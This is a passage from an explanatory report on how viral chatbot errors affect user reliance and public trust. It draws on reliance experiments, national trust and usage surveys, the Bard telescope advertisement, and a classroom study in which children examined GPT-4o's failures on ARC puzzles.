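The evidence on which link people chose is stronger than the evidence on later use. Raux registered the choice of link as a main outcome before the experiment began (*Human assessment of chatbot misunderstandings*, 2024). Later use was a secondary outcome that depended on getting data from the website. Its percentages correspond to only about 15 people in one group and six in the other, so a few individuals could have changed the result considerably.

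The researchers also looked for pairs of errors with an unusually large gap between them, so ordinary errors would probably produce a smaller effect. Both groups saw two errors, so the experiment does not show how many people would have chosen the chatbot after seeing none.

### Bids for a diagram tool

Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, tested whether errors on easy tasks also reduce reliance, meaning how far people use or act on a system's output. The 577 participants, all US adults, first watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams, ranging from a simple chain of three boxes to seven boxes with a fork or a loop. The tool failed on one, three or five of the diagrams, either the simplest or the most complex ones.

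For each new diagram, participants then named the highest price they would pay to use the tool, and the software drew a price at random. If that price was no higher than their bid, they paid it and wrote instructions for the tool, earning $0.50 if it produced the right diagram. Under these rules, people do best by bidding what they think an attempt is worth, because a lower bid could make them miss a worthwhile attempt and a higher one could make them overpay.

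| What participants had seen | Average bid |
|---|---|
| One error in ten | $0.27 |
| Three errors in ten | $0.24 |
| Five errors in ten | $0.21 |
| Errors on the simplest diagrams | $0.23 |
| Errors on the most complex diagrams | $0.25 |

More errors led to lower bids, as the researchers had expected. They had also predicted, in a plan registered in advance, that errors on simple diagrams would lower bids more. The bids differed slightly in that direction, but the difference could have been due to chance.

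The number of errors also affected bids less than one might expect. For someone who neither seeks nor avoids risk, a bid of $0.27 for a possible $0.50 implies a 54% chance of success, and a bid of $0.21 implies 42%. The tool's success rate in the demonstration fell much further, from 90% to 50%. One reason may be that participants now had to write the instructions themselves, so their bids also depended on how well they thought they could write them.

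### Why the results differ

The two studies' measurements are compatible, although the studies seem to disagree about whether failures on easy tasks are especially harmful. In the mathematics experiment, an easy failure lowered people's estimates by about five percentage points more than a hard one did. With a $0.50 reward, the same difference would change bids by about two and a half cents. Anthis and colleagues found a difference of about one cent, with a margin of error from roughly one cent in the opposite direction to three cents in the expected one. They planned their sample to detect a difference of about five cents, so they could easily have missed a smaller one.

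The parenting experiment is a weaker basis for comparison because it varied how strange the errors looked, not how easy the questions were. A tool that gets a three-box diagram wrong has failed at an easy task, but its error may look less bizarre than answering a question about car seats with baby food advice. People may react more to the strangeness of an error than to the ease of the task, and none of these experiments varied the two separately.

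The experiments also differed in how much information participants had. In the mathematics experiment, participants saw one result and had to infer everything else from it. The people bidding on diagrams had seen ten results and a summary with the percentage of errors. Someone who knows that a tool failed three times out of ten has less need to guess its ability from which tasks it failed.

Users could also learn the pattern of errors. If a tool fails on simple diagrams, they might bid less for those and more for complex ones, leaving the average bid about the same. Anthis and colleagues similarly suggest that people may accept an unusual pattern of errors as long as they can recognise it. Their example is a calculator, which people readily rely on even though it is far better than them at arithmetic and can't do anything else. They propose testing this by making errors harder to predict,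 for instance by linking them to unusual characters in a diagram's labels. Many viral failures are hard to predict, since a chatbot may miscount the letters in one word and get the next word right.

Another of their results is closer to what Dreyfuss and Raux found. Before and after the experiment, participants rated statements such as "Using AI increases my productivity". Errors on simple diagrams had a worse effect on these ratings than errors on complex ones, though the difference was statistically significant only in a test that looked for an effect in the expected direction. Failures on easy tasks may therefore change what people think of AI without changing what they will pay to use it a few minutes later.

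People's reactions to errors may also depend on how closely they follow AI. Anthis and colleagues asked participants how often they read or watched anything about AI, from news to films. Among those who rarely or never did, bids were significantly lower after five errors on simple diagrams than after five on complex ones. Participants who followed AI more closely showed no such difference. After five errors on simple diagrams, those who rarely or never followed AI bid about nine cents less than those who followed it more.

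The researchers think that people who see little about AI have weaker expectations of how it performs, so the kind of error influences them more. Alternatively, people who follow AI news may have already heard about the "strawberry" error and no longer be surprised when a system fails at something easy. If so, viral failures might have less effect on people who have seen many of them.

Both explanations are speculative. The researchers found the pattern while exploring the data and had not predicted it. They corrected for the number of comparisons, but each of the six conditions had only about 96 people, and only some of them rarely saw anything about AI. The question also asked about reading and watching, so the result does not show how experience using AI affects people's reactions.

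### Whether distrust spreads to other systems

A failure by one chatbot could lower trust in that chatbot's other abilities or in other companies' chatbots. There is more evidence on the first effect. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reports that people expect an AI agent's different abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence that they are not. It also reports that people tend to overestimate AI agents' performance relative to their own.

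This seems to conflict with Vafa and colleagues' finding that most answers did not change people's expectations about other questions. Both results can be true if people generalize mainly between subjects that seem related. Dreyfuss and Raux point out that people probably see mathematical ability as more closely connected to ability in physics than in literature. If so, a miscounted letter should damage trust in a chatbot's arithmetic more than in its poetry.

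The diagram experiment is weak evidence that distrust can also spread between systems. The statements about productivity referred to AI in general, not to the diagram tool, yet people's answers still depended on which errors the tool had made. But people could have been thinking of that tool when they answered. A direct test would show some participants a failure by one company's chatbot and others a success, then measure how willing both groups were to use another company's chatbot. None of the experiments described here did this.

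Distrust could also spread between models within one product. For instance, viewers of the "seventeen" clip might blame GPT-6 for GPT-Live-1's miscount because both carry the ChatGPT name. These experiments did not vary the product's name.

### How watching a viral clip differs

Participants in most of these experiments saw a system's successes as well as its failures, whereas a viral clip usually shows only the failure. The parents saw three useful answers before two bad ones, and even the worst version of the diagram tool succeeded half the time.

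The participants who predicted students' results also saw a random selection of cases, so each error was fair evidence of the model's accuracy. Viral clips are selected cases, so viewers should give them less weight, but the experiments did not test whether people do this. If they don't, a clip could lower trust more than the same error would in a laboratory.

Other differences could make the effect smaller. Participants had to pay attention, and most earned more if they judged the system accurately, while people scrolling through TikTok may laugh at a clip without forming any opinion of the system. Many viewers also use chatbots, and their own experience may influence them more than a stranger's video, whereas participants in the diagram experiment had never seen the tool before.

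The parenting experiment most resembles seeing a viral failure, since parents read strangers' conversations and could then decide whether to try the chatbot. But the researchers chose what the parents read, whereas people online choose whom to follow, and someone who already dislikes AI may be more likely to follow an account that mocks it. That makes it hard to tell from viewers' opinions alone whether the clips changed their minds. Viewers may also see dozens of clips over several months, often with comments on how to interpret them. The parents saw two errors in about five minutes, and the researchers tracked their use of the chatbot for only three weeks.

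## What is known about the effect on public trust

The longest of these experiments followed people for three weeks, but chatbot failures have been spreading for more than two years. If they have changed public opinion much, the change might appear in national surveys. The surveys measure four outcomes: how much people say they trust AI, what they believe it can do, whether they use it, and whether they check its answers. Each can change without the others. For example, someone who has seen a chatbot miscount the letters in "strawberry" can tell a pollster that chatbots are unreliable and still ask one for a recipe without checking the oven temperature it gives.

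### Reported trust

Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a telephone poll of 1,397 US adults, found that 21% thought in March 2026 that they could trust AI-generated information most or almost all of the time. The *AI Adoption Report* (2026), from NORC at the University of Chicago, found that 50% of 1,090 US adults had some or a lot of trust in the information AI provides in November 2025.

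Other surveys asked about trust differently. AP-NORC (2026), a research centre that NORC runs with the Associated Press, polled 1,036 US adults. Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025), in *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, surveyed more than 48,000 people for the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG. *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), from the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford, draws on the institute's annual survey of almost 100,000 people.

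| Survey | Place and date | What it asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University | US, March 2026 | How much of the time people can trust information generated by AI | 21% most or almost all of the time, 49% only some of the time, 27% hardly ever |
| NORC | US, November 2025 | How much people trust the information provided by AI | 5% a lot, 45% some, 31% not much, 19% not at all |
| AP-NORC | US, July–August 2026 | How confident people are that information from AI chatbots or search results is reliable and factual | 49% not very or not at all confident |
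| Gillespie and colleagues | 47 countries, November 2024 to January 2025 | Whether people are willing to trust AI systems | 46% willing |
| Reuters Institute | 48 markets, published June 2026 | Whether people trust news from AI chatbots | 20% trust it |

Differences in wording probably explain much of the gap between the first two polls. Quinnipiac combines "only some of the time" with "hardly ever" and reports that 76% of people have little trust in AI. Many of the same people could have told NORC that they had "some" trust. "Only some of the time" is a sensible answer about systems that are sometimes wrong, so people who chose it aren't necessarily hostile to AI.

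In April 2025, 22% of respondents to a Quinnipiac University (2025) poll chose one of the two most trusting answers, and that share had barely changed when Quinnipiac repeated the question the following March. AP-NORC found that confidence in AI information had improved somewhat since 2024. Reported trust did not collapse after the seahorse emoji and the car wash question went viral between the two Quinnipiac polls, though it might have risen without them.

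### Beliefs about what AI can do

Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) asked whether AI does various tasks better than people, worse or about as well. Between 2023 and 2026, the share answering "worse" fell by seven percentage points for driving a car, six for giving financial advice and five for giving medical advice. Most of the shift was to "about as well", and Americans still rated AI below people overall on every task asked about in both years.

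People's opinion of AI's abilities therefore improved slightly over a period that included most of the famous failures. But Gallup asked about professional work and homework, and someone's opinion of AI's medical advice might improve even if their opinion of its spelling gets worse.

In the same survey, the share of Americans who believe AI does more harm than good rose from 31% in 2025 to 39% in 2026. "Trust in AI" is too broad a label because people can consider a technology more capable than before and still like it less, perhaps for that reason.

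### Use despite low trust

*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults in February 2026. When asked, "Do you ever use an artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot like ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot?", 49% said yes. In August 2024, 33% had said yes to a question that began "Have you ever used". The older question also counted people who had tried a chatbot once and given up, so the increase was probably larger than these figures suggest.

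Other surveys also show growing use. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* found that the share of US adults who had used at least one major AI tool rose from 50% in November 2024 to 72%. Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* found that weekly use across Argentina, Denmark, France, Japan, the UK and the US rose from 18% to 34% in a year.

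In February, YouGov (2026) polled Americans for The Economist about both their use of AI and their trust in it. Of the respondents, 63% had used AI and 58% trusted it not much or not at all. These shares add up to 121%, so at least 21% of respondents must have used AI despite having little or no trust in it.

High use of AI can coexist with low trust in it, though Chetan Jaiswal, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, called the combination a striking "contradiction". Someone can use a chatbot to suggest a birthday message without trusting it on medicine. AI also comes with products that people use for other reasons. In the Pew survey, 60% said they read the AI summaries above search results, a larger share than said they use a chatbot.

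Average trust is also low partly because people who don't use AI trust it much less than those who do. The Reuters Institute's 2026 survey found that 44% of chatbot users trusted news from chatbots, compared with 17% of non-users. In NORC's poll, 80% of people who used AI daily in their personal lives had some or a lot of trust in it, compared with 20% of those who never used it personally. NORC suggests that familiarity builds confidence, but people who already trust AI are also more likely to start using it.

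Distrust seems to keep some people from using chatbots. Of the adults who told Pew they don't use them, 45% gave "I don't trust them to give accurate information" as a major reason, or about 23% of all US adults. Lack of interest (60%) and privacy (54%) were more common reasons. Pew did not ask where the distrust came from, so the result cannot confirm Axios's claim that mocking videos reduce the use of AI at work.

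### Checking of answers

Survey researchers often study whether people check AI answers by asking if they open the links beside them. In the Reuters Institute's six-country survey from June and July 2025, 33% of those who had seen AI search answers in the past week said they always or often clicked the links, and 28% said they rarely or never did.

People may click the links in AI search answers for reasons other than checking them. Among people who trusted the answers, 46% often clicked, compared with 20% of those who distrusted them. If people clicked mainly to catch errors, one would expect the opposite. The Reuters Institute suggests that people who click may want more information, or that finding the same information on the linked page makes them trust the answer more. People who distrust the answers may also skip them and go straight to ordinary results.

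The institute's 2026 survey asked people why they had clicked through from a chatbot's news answer. The most common reason, given by 51%, was wanting more detail. Chatbot users who clicked through were more likely than users of search engines or social media to say they wanted to verify the news, so at least some of them clicked out of caution.

In the Melbourne study, 66% of respondents said they relied on AI output without evaluating its accuracy, and 56% said AI had led to mistakes in their work, The New Times reports. All these figures are self-reported, and people may describe their own habits too generously. None of the surveys tracks checking over time, so it is unclear whether people have become more careful since 2024.

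### Why surveys cannot isolate viral failures

Even an influential clip would be hard to detect in a national poll. Suppose that a video reaches 20% of adults and that the share of them who trust AI falls by ten percentage points. The national figure then falls by:

0.20 × 10 = 2 points

Quinnipiac's 2026 poll has a margin of error of 3.3 points. For the difference between two polls of that precision, the margin is:

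√(3.3² + 3.3²) ≈ 4.7 points

The polls would probably not detect the change. Even two surveys as large as Pew's, each with a margin of error of 1.6 percentage points, could not reliably detect a change smaller than about 2.3 points.

A larger fall in trust would be easier to detect but could have many causes besides viral failures, such as worry about jobs or privacy. Between Quinnipiac's two polls, the share of Americans who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 56% to 70%. In the Pew survey, 71% thought AI would make their personal information less secure. News of serious harm is another possible cause, and a much better reason to lose trust in AI than a chatbot's mistake about a seahorse emoji. In January 2026, media around the world reported that people were using Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to make sexualised images of women and children without consent.

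Personal experience with AI also affects trust, in ways that are hard to predict. Regular users trust information from AI more than other people do, but Pew found that adults under 30, the age group most likely to use chatbots, were also the most likely to expect AI to harm society.

The timing of viral failures does not suggest a simple link with public trust either. In Gallup's surveys, the share of respondents who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, although the advice to put glue on pizza and the claim that "strawberry" has two r's both became famous in 2024. That share rose again in 2026, but so did the share expecting job losses.

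None of these surveys reports whether people had seen a viral failure. No published study appears to have measured people's trust before and after showing them a real viral clip, or to have tracked opinion around the time one went viral. The parenting experiment came closest because it used real chatbot errors, but those had not gone viral. A better study would randomly assign people to watch one of Husk's videos, a video of a chatbot succeeding or a video unrelated to AI, and then measure all four outcomes over several months.

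### Google Bard and the telescope

Share prices react faster than polls, and one famous chatbot error supposedly cost Google $100 billion in market value. On February 6, 2023, Google announced Bard, the chatbot it later renamed Gemini, with an animated advertisement on Twitter. In it, a user asks which discoveries by the James Webb Space Telescope would interest a nine-year-old. Bard's answer includes the claim that the telescope took the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system. Astronomers pointed out that the Very Large Telescope in Chile had photographed one in 2004.

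Reuters reported the error on February 8. Shares in Google's parent company, Alphabet, closed 7.7% lower that day, which reduced its market value by about $100 billion.

The error was only one possible cause of the fall in Alphabet's shares. On the same day, Google held an event in Paris that disappointed investors because it gave few details of how and when Bard would become part of Google's search engine. The day before, Microsoft had presented a version of its Bing search engine that used similar technology, so investors were already asking whether Google would lose its lead. The wider market also fell, with the Nasdaq Composite index down 1.7%. Alphabet's shares had risen by 4.6% on February 7, so after the fall they were only about 3.5% below their closing price on the day Google released the advertisement.

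Microsoft offers a rough comparison. Within a week of the company's presentation of the new Bing, the software engineer Dmitri Brereton showed that the chatbot had also made mistakes in it, including wrong figures from a financial report by the clothing company Gap. Microsoft's shares did not fall comparably. Investors probably cared less about the telescope error than about whether Google, which had far more to lose in search, had rushed out a product to catch up. The error may have strengthened that suspicion, but there is no sound way to estimate how much of the $100 billion loss it caused.

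The fall in Alphabet's share price doesn't measure public trust either, because shareholders were estimating the company's future profits and the public could not yet use Bard. The error also differs from most viral failures because few people would have spotted it without an astronomer's help. It became famous because it appeared in Google's own advertisement and the share price fell.

### Underestimation and overtrust

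Ridicule may well lead some viewers to underestimate AI. Someone who knows chatbots mainly from Husk's videos may not believe that such systems can prove difficult theorems, and may dismiss warnings about their misuse. But this does not describe the public as a whole. In the Pew survey, 63% of Americans said AI was advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly. In Quinnipiac's, 51% said development was faster than they had expected and 8% said slower. People who regarded AI as a joke would be unlikely to answer this way, although people can fear rapid progress without knowing what current systems can do.

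The surveys offer little support for the hope that laughing at failures teaches people to be careful, since many people say they distrust AI and many also say they rely on it without checking. *Anthropomorphism Is Breaking Our Ability to Judge AI* (Ball, 2026) quotes the psychologist Jim Everett, who says that people who know the risks can still "get lulled into a false sense of security" because AI is good enough for many tasks.

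Ball's main example is the news coverage of the scandal over Grok's images, when several major outlets reported that Grok or xAI had apologised and was fixing its safeguards. A user had asked Grok to write a "heartfelt apology", and Reuters included the result in its story as though it were a statement. xAI's press office had replied only "legacy media lies". Technology reporters presumably knew that chatbots make things up, but this text looked like the company statement they were expecting.

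Viral failures are poor practice for spotting plausible errors because the answers in them look wrong. Seeing an AI recommend glue on pizza doesn't help people notice an invented apology, a wrong phone number or a missing medical warning.

The same person can both underestimate AI and trust it too much. After seeing the "seventeen" clip, someone might decide that AI is too stupid to find a fault in a spreadsheet, which it might do well, and still accept a plausible date from a chatbot without looking it up. Distrusting AI more in general would make them more likely to check the date, but even less likely to try AI on the spreadsheet. Knowing which tasks a particular product handles badly would be more useful. For example, a viewer can learn from Husk that ChatGPT Voice has no timer, which is useful to know until OpenAI adds one.

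### Failures as teaching material

Teachers can show failures along with the context a clip leaves out. In *AI just keeps guessing*, Dangol, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tried this with 21 children aged 6 to 11 at a summer camp. They built a game from 12 ARC puzzles, in which the player works out a rule from pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. The children solved each puzzle themselves, then asked GPT-4o to solve it and explain its answer.

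At first the children expected GPT-4o to succeed, and one reasoned that "AI kind of knows everything". They burst out laughing when it failed at a puzzle they had found easy. One child pressed the button several times and saw the answer change each time, which a single screenshot could not have shown. This led to the remarks "AI just keeps guessing" and "AI is stupid".

They also compared the written explanations with the grids. In one case, GPT-4o wrote that it had coloured the middle cells teal and left the corners white, making a teal frame around a white centre. A boy thought the explanation was right and only the grid was wrong. A girl in the same group objected that a frame needs teal corners, so the explanation contradicted itself. Finding that contradiction is closer to the skill people need outside the classroom, because the error was in fluent text.

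In a second session, the children typed hints for the model, starting with vague ones and gradually specifying the pattern, background and colours. Dangol and colleagues found that the children's explanations of how AI reasons became more sophisticated when they could guide the model than when they only watched it fail.

The study does not establish a lasting benefit. It had no comparison group, and the children had already helped researchers design technology. Dangol and colleagues did not test whether the children became more critical of other AI systems. The children also knew the right answers because they had solved the puzzles first, an advantage people seldom have when they ask a chatbot for information.

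Examples of AI failures also go out of date. The researchers chose ARC puzzles partly because AI struggled with them, but the pre-release version of o3 had already done well on such puzzles before the study appeared in June 2025. Dangol and colleagues acknowledge that newer models do better, so a child who left the camp believing that AI can't solve pattern puzzles would soon have been wrong.

A fixed example can also create false confidence in AI. If a teacher uses the "strawberry" question in 2026, the chatbot will probably answer correctly, and the class may conclude that chatbots no longer make such mistakes. Pupils may also become too confident in their own ability to spot errors. Even an absurd error is easy to miss when nobody has said there is one. Dangol and colleagues describe middle school pupils who were researching prophets for a lesson on the novel *Persepolis*. An AI answer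 included the claim that "the Christian prophet Moses got chocolate stains out of T-shirts", and eighth graders wrote it down without questioning it.

Teachers could reduce these problems by giving the model and date of each example and running the question live several times. Dangol and colleagues suggest including both older and newer models so children can see how abilities change. A lesson could also mix correct answers with errors that pupils can find only by consulting another source. Researchers could then test whether pupils check more answers a few months later, and whether they still use AI for the tasks it does well.
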